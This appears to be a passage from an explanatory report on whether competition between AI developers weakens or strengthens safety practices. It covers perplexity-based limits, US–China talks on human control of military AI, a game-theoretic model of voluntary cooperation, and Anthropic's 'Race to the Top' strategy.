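OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing common perplexity limits until they can monitor their models better. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of 0.99. If these figures are natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or about 2.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76, or 2.1, and Pachocki expects another jump in ability between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as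 AI Safety Metric* (2026).

A shared limit would help only if each company could check that the others kept to it, and perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, other companies use different test data, and training a model to reason can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki admits all this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who still considers perplexity a better measure than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using the same computing power more efficiently. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the idea. By publishing its figures, OpenAI showed competitors more of its progress, which in the 2013 race model could make them less careful. Pachocki thought the need for common standards outweighed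 that risk.

Governments have moved more slowly. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks by November and planned a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xi also said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

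No written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also would not slow commercial development. Trump said at about the same time that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which leaves little room for the laws that Amodei and Altman want. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

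### Can competition make developers more careful?

Companies in most industries compete without abandoning safety, because customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue and regulators set minimum standards. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI, considered whether the same would be true of AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thought these forces would help but might be too weak. Customers cannot easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it, and regulators know less than the companies do.

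They then asked when a developer would keep to a safety standard without being forced. Let *p* be the chance that its rival keeps to the standard too. The developer gets *a* if both keep to it, *b* if only the developer does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. The developer does better by keeping to the standard when:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Each letter stands for something companies or governments can change. Cooperation becomes more likely if developers trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from joint restraint (a higher *a*) or lose less when a rival cheats (a higher *b*). It also becomes more likely if they gain less from cheating (a lower *c*) or if joint carelessness is worse for everyone (a lower *d*). With invented values of *a* = 4, *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, a developer keeps to the standard only if it thinks its rival is more than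 50% likely to do the same. If a government raises *b* to 1.5, perhaps by giving its contracts to careful companies, that threshold falls to 33%.

Embedded evaluators and published measurements mainly raise *p*, because they let a company see whether its rivals are being careful. A law that punished cheating would lower *c* and also raise *p*. The voluntary pauses of 2026 did little to change *b*, so a company that paused alone was still at a disadvantage.

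Amodei thinks competition can also help make developers more careful. In the strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which attracts good researchers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of this practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He insists that the strategy does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

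There is some evidence that developers copy one another's safety measures. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. Governments were partly responsible, however. Britain had asked the companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish such policies at the next summit, in Seoul. Altman's promise on embedded evaluators is a better example of copying, since it came soon after Amodei's and before the White House accord. But companies can copy weaker rules as easily as stronger ones. OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors resembles one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier.

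Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's efforts to lead encourage other companies to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can influence its rivals from second place. Whether the strategy has reduced risk overall depends on how much Anthropic has sped up the field, which nobody has measured. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

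### How much can be put down to rivalry?

The safety policies are the best evidence that rivals affect precautions, because OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the connection themselves. Even so, a company that wanted looser rules for other reasons, such as revenue, could use a reckless competitor as an excuse. Anthropic's change in February 2026 also had causes that did not depend on competition, including the difficulty of testing its models.

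The pauses show limits to what the leading companies will risk to stay ahead. But they are weak evidence that rivalry has no effect, because most followed public incidents that brought investigations and bad publicity. A company with no competitors would also have had reason to stop, and might have stopped for longer. Amodei also argues against a complete halt partly because of rivalry between countries, saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

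Two waiting periods give a rough idea of how much rivalry reduces caution. Acting alone, Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. According to Tech Trenches, it wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. If Amodei believes the longer wait is about right, competition accounts for most of the difference. But he has called the 14-day rule an experiment, and a company with the leading model would lose less than its rivals from a rule that slowed everyone.
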